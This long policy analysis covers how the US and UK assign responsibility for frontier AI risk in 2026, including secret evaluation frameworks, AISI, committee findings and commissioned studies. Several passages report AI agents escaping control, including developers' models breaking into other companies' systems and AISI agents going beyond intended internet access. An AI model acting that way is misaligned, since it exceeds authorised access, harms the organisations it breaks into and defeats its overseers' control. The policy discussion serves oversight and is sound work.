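A White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The companies agreed to the arrangement, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported, but the administration did not plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

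After the deadline, the United States had a finished procedure and a group of companies willing to follow it. The public did not know the threshold for a covered model, which models had met it or who the trusted partners were. Semafor reported that officials expected the framework to match the evaluations already under way, so the framework may have changed less in practice than the order suggested.

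In June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, the government let the company make them available again after the two sides had worked on security. Officials then worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government a cyber model before releasing it later that month.

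So the executive branch can sometimes keep a model off the market, even if Executive Order 14409 doesn't provide for it. But Congress wrote export controls mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, and they are an awkward way to judge whether a model is safe for Americans to use. The episode also makes it less clear that submitting a model is voluntary, because a company deciding whether to submit its next one knows what happened to Anthropic. CRS suggested that Congress consider how that case might affect compliance.

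CAISI's position after August is less clear. The order did not cancel CAISI's agreements with the five developers, which cover biological and other risks that the NSA's benchmark leaves out. But the office was poorly equipped to use them. It had lost two directors since April, one within days of his hiring, and the head of NIST was standing in. It had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

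*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, cites two anonymous former officials who said the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that politics would influence the center's findings, or that officials would soften them to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By then it had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

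An informal reporting line makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If CAISI missed a dangerous capability, the Commerce Secretary could say the White House had been directing the work, and the White House could point out that the center is part of the Commerce Department.

### Arguments over secrecy and voluntary terms

Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Secrecy and voluntary compliance make each other worse. Outsiders can check whether a company keeps a public promise, and a court can enforce a secret order, but only the company and the government know whether a secret, voluntary promise is being kept.

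On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation led the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security. But they argued that it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, structure and requirements, because early access to models brings the power to deny or restrict everyone else's access.

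The letter also argued that if only the largest companies know the rules, they can prepare while smaller and open-source developers cannot, and the largest companies may end up shaping the rules to suit themselves. Semafor's reporting gives this some support, since companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to opt into something they had not seen. The letter added that Congress could not sensibly write its own law on frontier AI without knowing what the administration was already doing.

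Mingyan Liu makes a more technical criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She argues that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, are private non-profits with long-term contracts to do research for a US agency. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

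She argues for these centres because their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would judge. That is an advantage over most private testing firms. But the centres do depend on the Defense Department, which contains the NSA, the agency they were meant to check, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies. Their findings would also presumably stay classified, so even if they caught errors in the tests, the public would have to trust that someone had acted on them.

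The administration has explained its preference for voluntary terms more fully than it has explained its secrecy. The order opens by crediting American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to burden it with regulation. The 2025 plan also argued that AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy" at such an early stage. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance repeated the preference for working with companies over regulating them in remarks in late September. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO starts the next phase of AI cybersecurity policy* describes the result as governing AI through security policy and government purchasing instead of a regulatory regime.

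Trump would have needed Congress for a licensing system, but he could have tried to demand reports from developers under the Defense Production Act, as Biden had.

Forlini found it unclear whether the White House wanted secrecy to protect national security, to avoid comments from outside experts or for some other reason. There is a good case for hiding the benchmark, because publishing it would show foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous and could let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. Developers also need to know that officials will protect their trade secrets, and CRS warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would attract attackers. These concerns don't explain why the public can't know how long a review lasts, who takes part or how a company can challenge a decision. Aviation regulators publish their procedures even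 though some of the security information they handle is secret.

### The June 2026 memorandum

Three days after signing Executive Order 14409, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which deals mainly with the government's own use of AI. It directs the military and intelligence agencies to work with companies to give national security staff the most advanced models. This was already happening. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum notes that in May the War Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks.

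The memorandum also directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI technology. According to CRS, this help could include joint testing and technical support. The NSA acts through its AI Security Center, which gives it a channel to developers in addition to the review framework.

The passage most relevant to loss of control requires agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It gives each national security agency some responsibility for the AI it uses, but does not cover a model that a company trains and runs for its own customers.

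Biden's 2024 memorandum seems to have ended at the same time. LeoDex's *Trump signs executive order to accelerate AI in military and intelligence* reports that the new memorandum rescinded it, but LeoDex is not a strong source, and the same article wrongly describes the 30-day review as mandatory. If the article is right about the rescission, the clearest federal division of testing by type of risk, including the only mention of autonomy, lapsed in June 2026.

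### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The change of term does not alter any office's duties, but the definition could affect them if a later law or order uses it to set them out.

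Five days later, after a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on social media. Its leader is Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission who had become Director of National Intelligence in August. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Accounts of the leadership differ slightly. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, says Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are in charge, while The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports four leaders.

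Trump said that the Force would coordinate federal work on AI, keep the country in the lead, and protect and improve American lives. It would also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). He did not say what powers it would have or who would oversee it.

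The White House told the Associated Press in November that Trump had "formally established" the Force, but no founding order appears to be public, so its legal basis is hard to judge. An order could not have given the Force new authority over companies anyway, so it is best understood as a coordinating body whose members use the powers they already have. Bessent's department shares the review framework and runs the clearinghouse. The FTC can sue a company for deceiving its customers, although the 2025 plan had called for a review of the commission's earlier investigations in case they burdened AI. According to ODNI's *Leadership*, Clayton heads the intelligence agencies and directs the national intelligence programme, so he has some influence over the NSA. He cannot regulate private developers.

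The choice of an intelligence director as leader still indicates something about priorities. He is well placed to learn what China is building or which hackers are using American models, but less well placed to judge whether a company has tested its own model properly. His office also does much of its work in secret, which would do little to satisfy the framework's critics. The only visible steps so far are announcing the Force, holding or promising consultations, and formally setting it up. There is no public sign that it has settled a dispute between departments or intervened in a model release.

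### Who holds what in December 2026

The table sets out the division of work that these orders and agreements had left by December 2026. It covers the federal government only.

| Job | Who holds it | What nobody holds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The NSA for cyber capabilities, under the voluntary framework; CAISI for cyber, biological and chemical risks, by agreement with five developers | A general power to make developers submit their models |
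| Standards | NIST, including CAISI, for voluntary technical guidance; the NSA for the classified cyber threshold | Binding safety standards for frontier models |
| Cyber defence | CISA for civilian agencies; the War Department for its own systems; Treasury for the vulnerability clearinghouse | No major gap, though companies join the clearinghouse by choice |
| Biological risk | Health and Human Services and Agriculture for dangerous pathogens; the White House science office for policy on synthetic DNA; CAISI for tests of models | The job of deciding whether a model gives too much help with pathogens to be released |
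| Loss of control | Military and intelligence agencies for the AI they use; DARPA for research | Prevention in commercial models, and the job of stopping a model that its developer cannot stop |
| Incident response | CISA and the FBI for computer break-ins; the Justice Department for prosecutions | The job of finding out why a model misbehaved and making its developer fix it |

Cyber defence is the best-covered area because the agencies responsible for it already had staff and budgets for the work, and because CISA can give orders to other civilian agencies. Loss of control has the weakest coverage.

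Events in the summer of 2026 tested the arrangements in the last two rows. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models. A victim could call on CISA or the FBI for help, as after any intrusion. Executive Order 14409 tells prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, but nobody at Anthropic had intended its models to break into real systems during the company's security tests. The order's review might not have helped either, because it gives the government access to a finished model shortly before release, and a model can escape earlier, while its developer is still testing it.

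The administration responded mainly by asking the companies for what Trump called "tremendous self-policing", through a voluntary safety pact that leading developers joined in September. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Trump also commissioned his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel drawn largely from outside the government, to write a report on the risks.

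## How Britain names an owner for each national risk, and where AI fits

The British government keeps a list of the most serious risks facing the country and makes one department responsible for each, so that ownership is settled before anything goes wrong. Advanced AI fits this system badly. Officials have treated it mostly as a slow pressure that makes other risks worse, and in July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that handled AI.

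### How a risk gets an owner

The list is the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, explained the method in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) adds the scoring rules. The process runs roughly as follows:

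1. Officials consult scientists, practitioners and other experts to identify risks.
2. Each risk goes to a lead department, normally the one that already deals with the subject from day to day.
3. Officials and experts write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that is still plausible once they have set aside highly unlikely extremes.
4. The lead department scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. It looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts, because those threats change faster.
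5. Expert panels, each with an independent chair, challenge the assessment.
6. The government publishes an external version, the National Risk Register, which leaves out some highly sensitive risks.
7. The lead department makes sure that plans exist for preparation, response and recovery.

A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, for example, scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, a chance of between 5% and 25%. The scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill.

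Individuals within departments also own risks. Dearden (2025) said in *Department for Business and Trade*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that each of that department's risks on the register had a designated owner on its staff. The secretary of state and the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, were ultimately responsible.

The Cabinet Office runs the system through its COBR Directorate, named after the briefing rooms where ministers meet in a crisis. The directorate monitors risks, decides which need more preparation and coordinates the lead departments. It has more influence than most coordinating bodies because the Cabinet Office has taken a stronger leading role in nationwide emergencies since the Covid-19 pandemic. The Cabinet Office is also setting up panels of outside experts to examine how well the government has prepared for such emergencies, and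 it ran a pilot in December 2025.

### The Lords' criticism in 2021

Covid-19 showed that a risk can have an owner and still catch the government unprepared. Officials had ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks, but they planned for influenza. The opening speaker in a House of Lords debate on the subject in January 2023 recalled official advice that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths, and said that Covid-19 had by then caused about 211,000.

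*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, criticised the lead-department model. The committee thought that departments planned for their own risks with too little outside challenge, and that the model coped poorly with risks that spread across departments. It recommended a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer.

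In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with "the spirit" of the report but kept the lead-department model. The government has since added checks within the Cabinet Office instead of creating the separate office. The outside panels partly address the complaint about a lack of challenge. They help less with risks that cross departmental boundaries, because each risk must still be assigned to a department, and half a dozen departments could plausibly be responsible for a general-purpose AI model.

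### AI in the National Risk Register

The register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. The government classed AI as a chronic risk in its 2023 register, according to Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk*.

The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) is the first official assessment devoted to chronic risks, and it covers 26 of them. AI has its own entry, under technology and cyber security. Officials assess chronic risks by a separate method, so AI does not appear on the grid that ranks risks such as pandemics and power cuts.

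The latest register, published on 14 July 2026, contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Its guide still classes AI as a chronic risk, and any department that owns an acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, could make that risk worse. For instance, attackers can use AI to automate cyberattacks, which makes the attacks faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. The new acute risks that the guide describes include a cyberattack on water infrastructure, a large-scale digital failure and interference in democracy, but not an AI system escaping human control.

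This works reasonably well for weaponization risk, because the department that owns the risk of biological attack still owns it when the attack is planned with the help of AI. Loss-of-control risk doesn't fall under any existing risk that a department already owns. It also fits the chronic label poorly, since a system that suddenly started breaking into hospitals or power networks would be an emergency rather than a gradual harm.

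In February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, then a minister there, replied that the government kept all risks under review and already referred to AI as a chronic risk. He also pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so DSIT was the closest thing to a lead department for AI.

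The classified assessment may contain a loss-of-control scenario. There is also a good reason to leave one out, because the method requires a probability over two or five years, and American agencies struggled to estimate likelihoods even for AI in dams and hospitals. But British officials did estimate the likelihood of a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. They could draw on a long history of pandemics, which AI lacks, but the register's bands are wide enough to allow a rough guess. Without a scenario, this system does not oblige any particular department to plan for the risk.

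### Who answers for AI after July 2026

Burnham's government broke up DSIT within a week of the register's publication. It split the department's work among the Cabinet Office, an enlarged business department and the culture department, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). In August the committee's chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, was still asking where DSIT's teams would go. The press had reported some destinations, but ministers had not confirmed them, as Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) noted.

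Kanishka Narayan, a former junior minister at DSIT, took over responsibility for AI policy. On 20 July he became Minister for Artificial Intelligence, a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the new business department, with the right to attend Cabinet.

The promotion gives the government a more senior spokesman on AI and puts him close to the officials who run the resilience system. But the lead-department model depends on clear accountability through one department, and Narayan is accountable through two. One exists largely to promote growth, which could conflict with restricting a profitable product. The other, the Cabinet Office, is supposed to coordinate risk owners and check their preparations. Narayan has made his main statements on AI safety from the Cabinet Office, so the department that checks other owners now appears to own this risk itself, wholly or partly.

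### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

Much of the government's knowledge about frontier models comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September (Narayan, 2026), AISI studies what the most advanced systems can do and what risks they pose, works with developers to make models safer before release, and gives ministers independent evidence. By then, its tests had found that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

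The institute can test a model, publish results and advise its developer or the prime minister, but it cannot demand a model, punish a developer for withholding one or stop a release. Developers may be more willing to show unreleased models to testers who cannot punish them, which is the best argument for not giving the institute these powers. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow louder.

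The escapes of summer 2026 also tested the British arrangements, and one happened at AISI itself. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, and they went beyond what their operators intended. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published its findings. It then began tightening internet access and monitoring its tests in real time.

Narayan told Parliament that existing security practices, combined with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents, and that the organisations affected had met their own countries' cyber security standards. If both statements are right, it was mostly the people running the agents who had not taken precautions. Yet much of the work he listed would protect possible victims, including a bill on the cyber defences of critical services and £210 million for the government's own systems. New official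 guidance on deploying agents securely came closer to addressing the source of the problem, as did a £115 million commitment to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a government team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents.

Three days earlier, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah had asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. In his statement, Narayan did not announce any duty for developers to report an escape or contain their agents.

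### Two committees' findings in 2026

A week after that statement, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that many British regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". People whose cases fall between regulators can therefore get no redress. The committee, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, had taken more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. It called for an AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and more responsibility for the companies that build AI systems, which often pass liability on to the businesses using those systems.

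The committee's evidence mainly concerned discrimination, privacy and redress, including cases such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. A regulator designed for those harms would not necessarily be able to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. But the committee's finding about coordination probably applies more strongly to catastrophic risks, since existing regulators at least have duties concerning privacy and discrimination.

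The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, dealt with frontier AI directly. The MPs praised AISI's work but stressed that it "is not a regulator". They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute and the company disagree about safety. They identified ten gaps, which the table groups by the part of a risk owner's job that each affects.

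| Part of the job | What the committee found missing or inadequate |
|---|---|
| Setting limits | Definitions of acceptable harm and thresholds for risk |
| Finding out about the danger | Legal powers to obtain access to models; independent verification of safety claims; evidence of safety before release; mandatory incident reporting; protection for whistleblowers |
| Making a developer act | Controls on training, containment and internal use before release; power to restrict or halt deployment; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
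| Dealing with harm afterwards | Liability and redress |

Half of the gaps concern information. Britain's method starts with a lead department assessing a risk's likelihood and impact, which it cannot do well if developers decide what it sees. Irreversible releases are mainly those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a later order to withdraw one would achieve little.

The MPs recommended new regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. They also wanted ministers, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. AISI could then concentrate on testing while another body handled enforcement, much as the United States separates aviation investigators from the aviation regulator.

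The customary two months for a government reply ended in mid-November for the human rights committee and runs into January 2027 for the business committee. In the meantime, Narayan set out the government's general position in a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair. She wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left open both passing a new law and taking no action.

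Burnham went further on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The prime minister quoted a letter AISI had sent him the day before. It warned, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He then proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and rapid reporting of incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good.

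Byrne said the principles echoed his committee's report. The second and third correspond to several gaps the report identified, but Burnham presented the principles as the start of an international conversation ahead of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and he did not announce a bill.

### An owner without powers

The Cabinet Office justifies the lead-department model by saying that lead departments have the most relevant expertise, relationships and "levers". For AI, the British government has a good deal of expertise in AISI, which also has working relationships with the main developers, but the government has few levers. The department responsible for flooding can pay for flood defences itself, whereas the AI minister has to persuade a company to improve its safeguards.

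An owner in this position still makes some difference. When AI agents escaped in the summer, MPs knew which minister to write to, and within weeks he had told Parliament what had happened and what the government was doing about it. AISI could also send its warning straight to the prime minister, who repeated it in public the next day and cited the institute as one reason for his intervention. CAISI, by contrast, had stopped publishing its evaluations. AISI's findings reach someone who has to answer questions about them, even though AISI is not a legal owner of the risk either.

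Naming an owner makes a failure easier to trace to a minister, but not much less likely. Apart from AISI's own case, Narayan's account depended on what OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to disclose. If they had kept quiet, he might have had little to tell Parliament. And if one of them had announced that it would carry on as before, he could have objected, but he had no general power to stop it.

New statutory powers would help less in Britain than in the United States, because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. Britain could require evidence of safety before a company sold a model to British customers, and it could regulate laboratories in Britain, but it could not inspect a training run in California. Even a British risk owner with every power on the committee's list would depend on other governments to oversee training abroad.

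## How an outside contractor comes to write a government's risk assessment

Britain has its own institute for testing AI models, yet it still pays outsiders to write some of its assessments. In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, which then handled AI, hired Mila, a research institute in Montreal, to produce the second *International AI Safety Report* for £720,000, according to the public notice of the award, *International Resource* (2025). Departments without such an institute have even more reason to buy advice. A department can also commission a study without having any power over AI developers, so this is among the few things it can do about a risk it isn't responsible for.

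### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose an official in a US department realises that nobody has studied how the government would cope with an AI agent that escaped from its developer. Her office cannot regulate developers, but it can pay for a study.

The official first has to describe what the department wants to buy. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal purchases, and the Trump administration has been rewriting it. Part 7 of the new text, *FAR Overhaul*, tells agencies to start planning as soon as they identify a need. She would bring together contracting, budget, legal and technical staff, look up the plans for similar purchases and find out which organisations could do the work. The rules discourage rushed requests, which generally reduce competition and raise prices.

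This stage mainly produces the statement of work, which lists the questions the contractor must answer. If the statement mentions only attacks that use AI, the contractor has no duty to examine loss of control, and readers may later take the omission as a sign that the risk is low.

Next she needs money. An office can often fund a modest study from its existing budget, and the study can be a convenient purchase if the office has money left to spend before the fiscal year ends.

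Planners should use existing contracts where appropriate, including those of other agencies, before awarding new ones. If none fits, the office can publish a tender or, for research, issue a broad agency announcement, which is an open call for proposals across a whole field. Scientific reviewers then judge each proposal on its merits without having to rank it against the others, which suits a problem that nobody yet knows how to study. Part 35 of *FAR Overhaul*, on research contracts, also covers firms that bring an idea from their own privately funded research. Officials may be able to negotiate with such a firm directly, without a competition.

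Officials seldom award research contracts on price. Under Part 35, they should choose the organisation with the best ideas and the most expertise, considering its understanding of the problem, approach, staff and experience. These criteria are sensible, but experience is hard to judge in a subject as new as escaping AI agents, and requiring it favours organisations that have already worked for the government.

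The winning contractor might deliver a work plan, interim briefings, a draft and a final report. Officials check these against the statement of work, and only a government employee may accept or reject them. Officials can reasonably correct facts and ask for clearer arguments, but if they rewrite the conclusions, the department loses the independent view it paid for.

Finally, the department decides whether to publish the report. Part 35 encourages agencies to share research results with other agencies and the private sector, subject to security and data protection rules, but it leaves the department a good deal of discretion to post the report online, send it to a few offices or not circulate it at all.

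The British purchase was quick because there was no competition. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced on 23 April 2025 that it intended to give the work to Mila, and it awarded the contract on 19 May. It expected the contract to run from 3 June until the end of March 2026. A minister had already more or less settled who would get the contract by appointing Mila's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as the report's chair. Bengio was to decide the report's scope and select its writers. Officials wanted those writers to be accountable to him, and argued that no other organisation could provide this.

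### Two American studies from 2017

American security agencies were buying advice about advanced AI well before chatbots made it a public issue. In 2016 the Defense Department's research office asked JASON, a group of academic scientists that has advised the government since 1960, to explain recent advances in AI. The department contracted with JASON through MITRE, a non-profit that operates several federally funded research centres.

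The statement of work included four yes/no questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could do any intellectual task a person can. One was whether researchers had made the breakthroughs AGI would need. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) answered, "Generally speaking, no." Asked whether people could trust such systems to perform correctly, the scientists replied that methods for verifying AI agents were immature. They advised the department to keep its AGI research modest and wrote that, to most computer scientists, claims of an existential threat from AI "seem at best uninformed".

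The Pentagon official who sponsored the study arranged formal briefings for the scientists on three days in June and July 2016. All were unclassified, and most of the speakers were academics. The report is dated January 2017. There is no sign that the official steered the result, but a sponsor who writes the questions and arranges the speakers has considerable influence before anyone starts drafting.

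JASON thought the technologies behind the AI boom might have only a modest effect on AGI, but this turned out to be wrong over the next decade. Its finding that only large organisations with big datasets and many chips could do cutting-edge research has been much more accurate.

Later in 2017, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan at Harvard's Belfer Center wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* for Jason Matheny, then head of IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. They compared AI with earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons, aircraft and biotechnology, and concluded that it could affect national security as much as they had. One of the three goals they proposed for US policy was to reduce catastrophic risk.

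The two studies reached officials within months of each other, and JASON dismissed a danger that Allen and Chan wanted the government to plan for. Much of this difference probably comes from the questions each study addressed. JASON's sponsor asked mainly what the science could do at the time, while Allen and Chan examined what further progress would mean for security.

### Four routes to an outside report

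A department or the legislature can also choose what kind of outsider to use. One option is a competitive contract, awarded to the best bidder. Another is a federally funded research centre, which works under a long-term agreement with a sponsoring agency. A legislature can also create a temporary commission by statute, and a government can appoint an expert panel and give it a secretariat.

The costs vary widely. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, offered €9,080,000 in a tender for technical help with AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The State Department's contract with Gladstone was worth $250,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) puts the cost of American commissions at several hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million.

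| Route | Cost | Speed | Access to secrets | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competed contract | Set by the bids; €9.08 million for the EU's six-part tender | Months to choose a winner, then the work itself | Only what officials share, and staff need clearances for classified material | The firm reaches its own conclusions but may want more contracts |
| Federally funded research centre | Depends on the task; the sponsor keeps up fairly steady support | Quick to start, because the agreement already exists | The best of the four, with special access to government data, staff and facilities | No commercial conflicts allowed, but heavy dependence on the sponsor |
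| Statutory commission | Several hundred thousand dollars to over $10 million | From under six months to three years or more, once a law has passed | Depends on the statute and the members' clearances | Outside departmental control, though politicians appoint members |
| Expert panel with a secretariat | £720,000 for the writers and production of one report, plus the secretariat | About ten months for the 2026 report | Little, if the panel has to publish its evidence | The chair controls the content, but the host government appoints the chair |

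A federally funded research centre works under an agreement of up to five years, and its sponsor must review the need for the centre before renewing the agreement. The work must fit the centre's purpose, so an agency can't simply ask a centre that studies aircraft to study a question about chatbots. Setting up a new centre takes time because the sponsor normally has to invite public comments at least 90 days before the contract. The military departments, Homeland Security and NASA also cannot spend defence money on a new centre until 60 days after reporting to Congress.

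Congress struggles with problems that no single department is responsible for, because its committees divide up subjects much as departments do. A temporary commission can work across those boundaries. Congress has created more than 170 commissions since 1989, including the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Some are substantial organisations, such as the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had 80 full-time paid staff. Five times, Congress had a commission recommend which military bases to close, and considered each list under a fast procedure that made it much harder to ignore. Most commissions get no such procedure, and legislators can set their reports aside.

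Outside advisers also depend on someone continuing to want their advice. In 2019 the Pentagon moved to end its contract with JASON. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) saw this as part of a wider trend of agencies limiting independent scientific advice, and noted that the Navy had recently closed its research advisory committee. The agency in charge of nuclear weapons offered to take over the JASON contract. Later that year, the Federation reported, Congress directed the Defense Department to make a new arrangement with the group under a different office. JASON survived because it had supporters in Congress and another agency willing to take the contract, and a small firm with one unwelcome report might have neither.

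### What US law allows a contractor to do

Contractors may advise on policy but may not make it. *7.503 Policy* (2026), the relevant part of the FAR, lists "inherently governmental functions" that agencies cannot hand to a contractor. These functions include determining agency policy and foreign policy, setting budget priorities, approving licences and drafting replies to letters from Congress. Contractors may supply analyses, feasibility studies and "strategy options" for officials to use in developing policy, and may help to develop regulations. A firm can therefore recommend a licensing system for frontier models, but an official has to decide whether to pursue it.

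Before issuing the tender, the agency must determine in writing that the contract includes none of the forbidden functions. It should also consider how far the arrangement would restrict officials' discretion and accountability, because permitted work can come close to being forbidden if the agency manages it loosely. For example, if nobody in a department can judge a contractor's analysis of how an AI agent might escape, the official who signs the decision may have no real basis for choosing anything except what the contractor recommended.

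Gladstone's plan carries a disclaimer saying that its views belong to the authors. A contractor can recommend policy but not set it, and the disclaimer stops foreign governments and reporters from reading a recommendation as an official position.

Rules on organisational conflicts of interest cover contractors whose other business could distort their work. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025) would define three forms of conflict. *Preventing the Fox From Guarding the Henhouse*, a guide by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that two of these are ways of gaining an unfair competitive advantage.

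- **Impaired objectivity.** The contractor has a stake in the answer, as when an AI developer assesses the danger of its own model.
- **Biased ground rules.** The contractor helps to write the requirements for a later contract and then bids for it.
- **Unequal access to information.** The contractor learns government plans or competitors' secrets through one contract and can use them to win another.

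The definitions came from years of case law, but they are not yet part of the FAR. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* notes that the rewrite of the regulation left them out and that the FAR Council planned to deal with them later. On 23 June 2026 the council published proposed rules for 20 parts of the FAR, with no date for final ones, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Until the council acts, contracting officers have to rely on the older, vaguer rules.

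Expert panels come under a separate law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains that the law generally applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a committee with at least one member from outside the federal workforce. The current rules, in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), require an agency that wants such a committee to justify it in writing, announce it publicly and file a charter before the first meeting. The agency must also seek a fair balance of viewpoints. The committee normally expires after two years unless it is renewed.

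The rules exempt committees that outside bodies create and the executive branch does not control. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) gave a contractor's committee as an example, and the current text drops the example but keeps the principle. A contractor can therefore gather its own experts in private, without balancing their views, while a department that appointed the same people as a committee would have to follow the act. This gives an official who wants candid advice quickly a reason to buy a report, but the public may never learn whom the contractor consulted.

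The act also has an exemption for national security. The Director of National Intelligence can exempt his own office's committees, so Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, could have his office convene a panel of outsiders to advise him on AI without opening the panel's meetings to the public.

### Why departments buy advice, and what they may lose

The most obvious reason departments use contractors is that they lack the expertise themselves. Few people understand how frontier models fail, and most of them work for developers, universities or small research groups. A contract lets a department hire several of them for a few months without creating permanent posts or matching developers' salaries.

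Hiring a contractor can also be faster. Mila's contract took ten months, and an office that wanted its own team might spend that long getting permission to hire. Using a contractor also lets the government keep some distance from the conclusions. The Congressional Research Service suggests, for example, that commission members may find it easier to propose something unpopular because they often hold no elected office.

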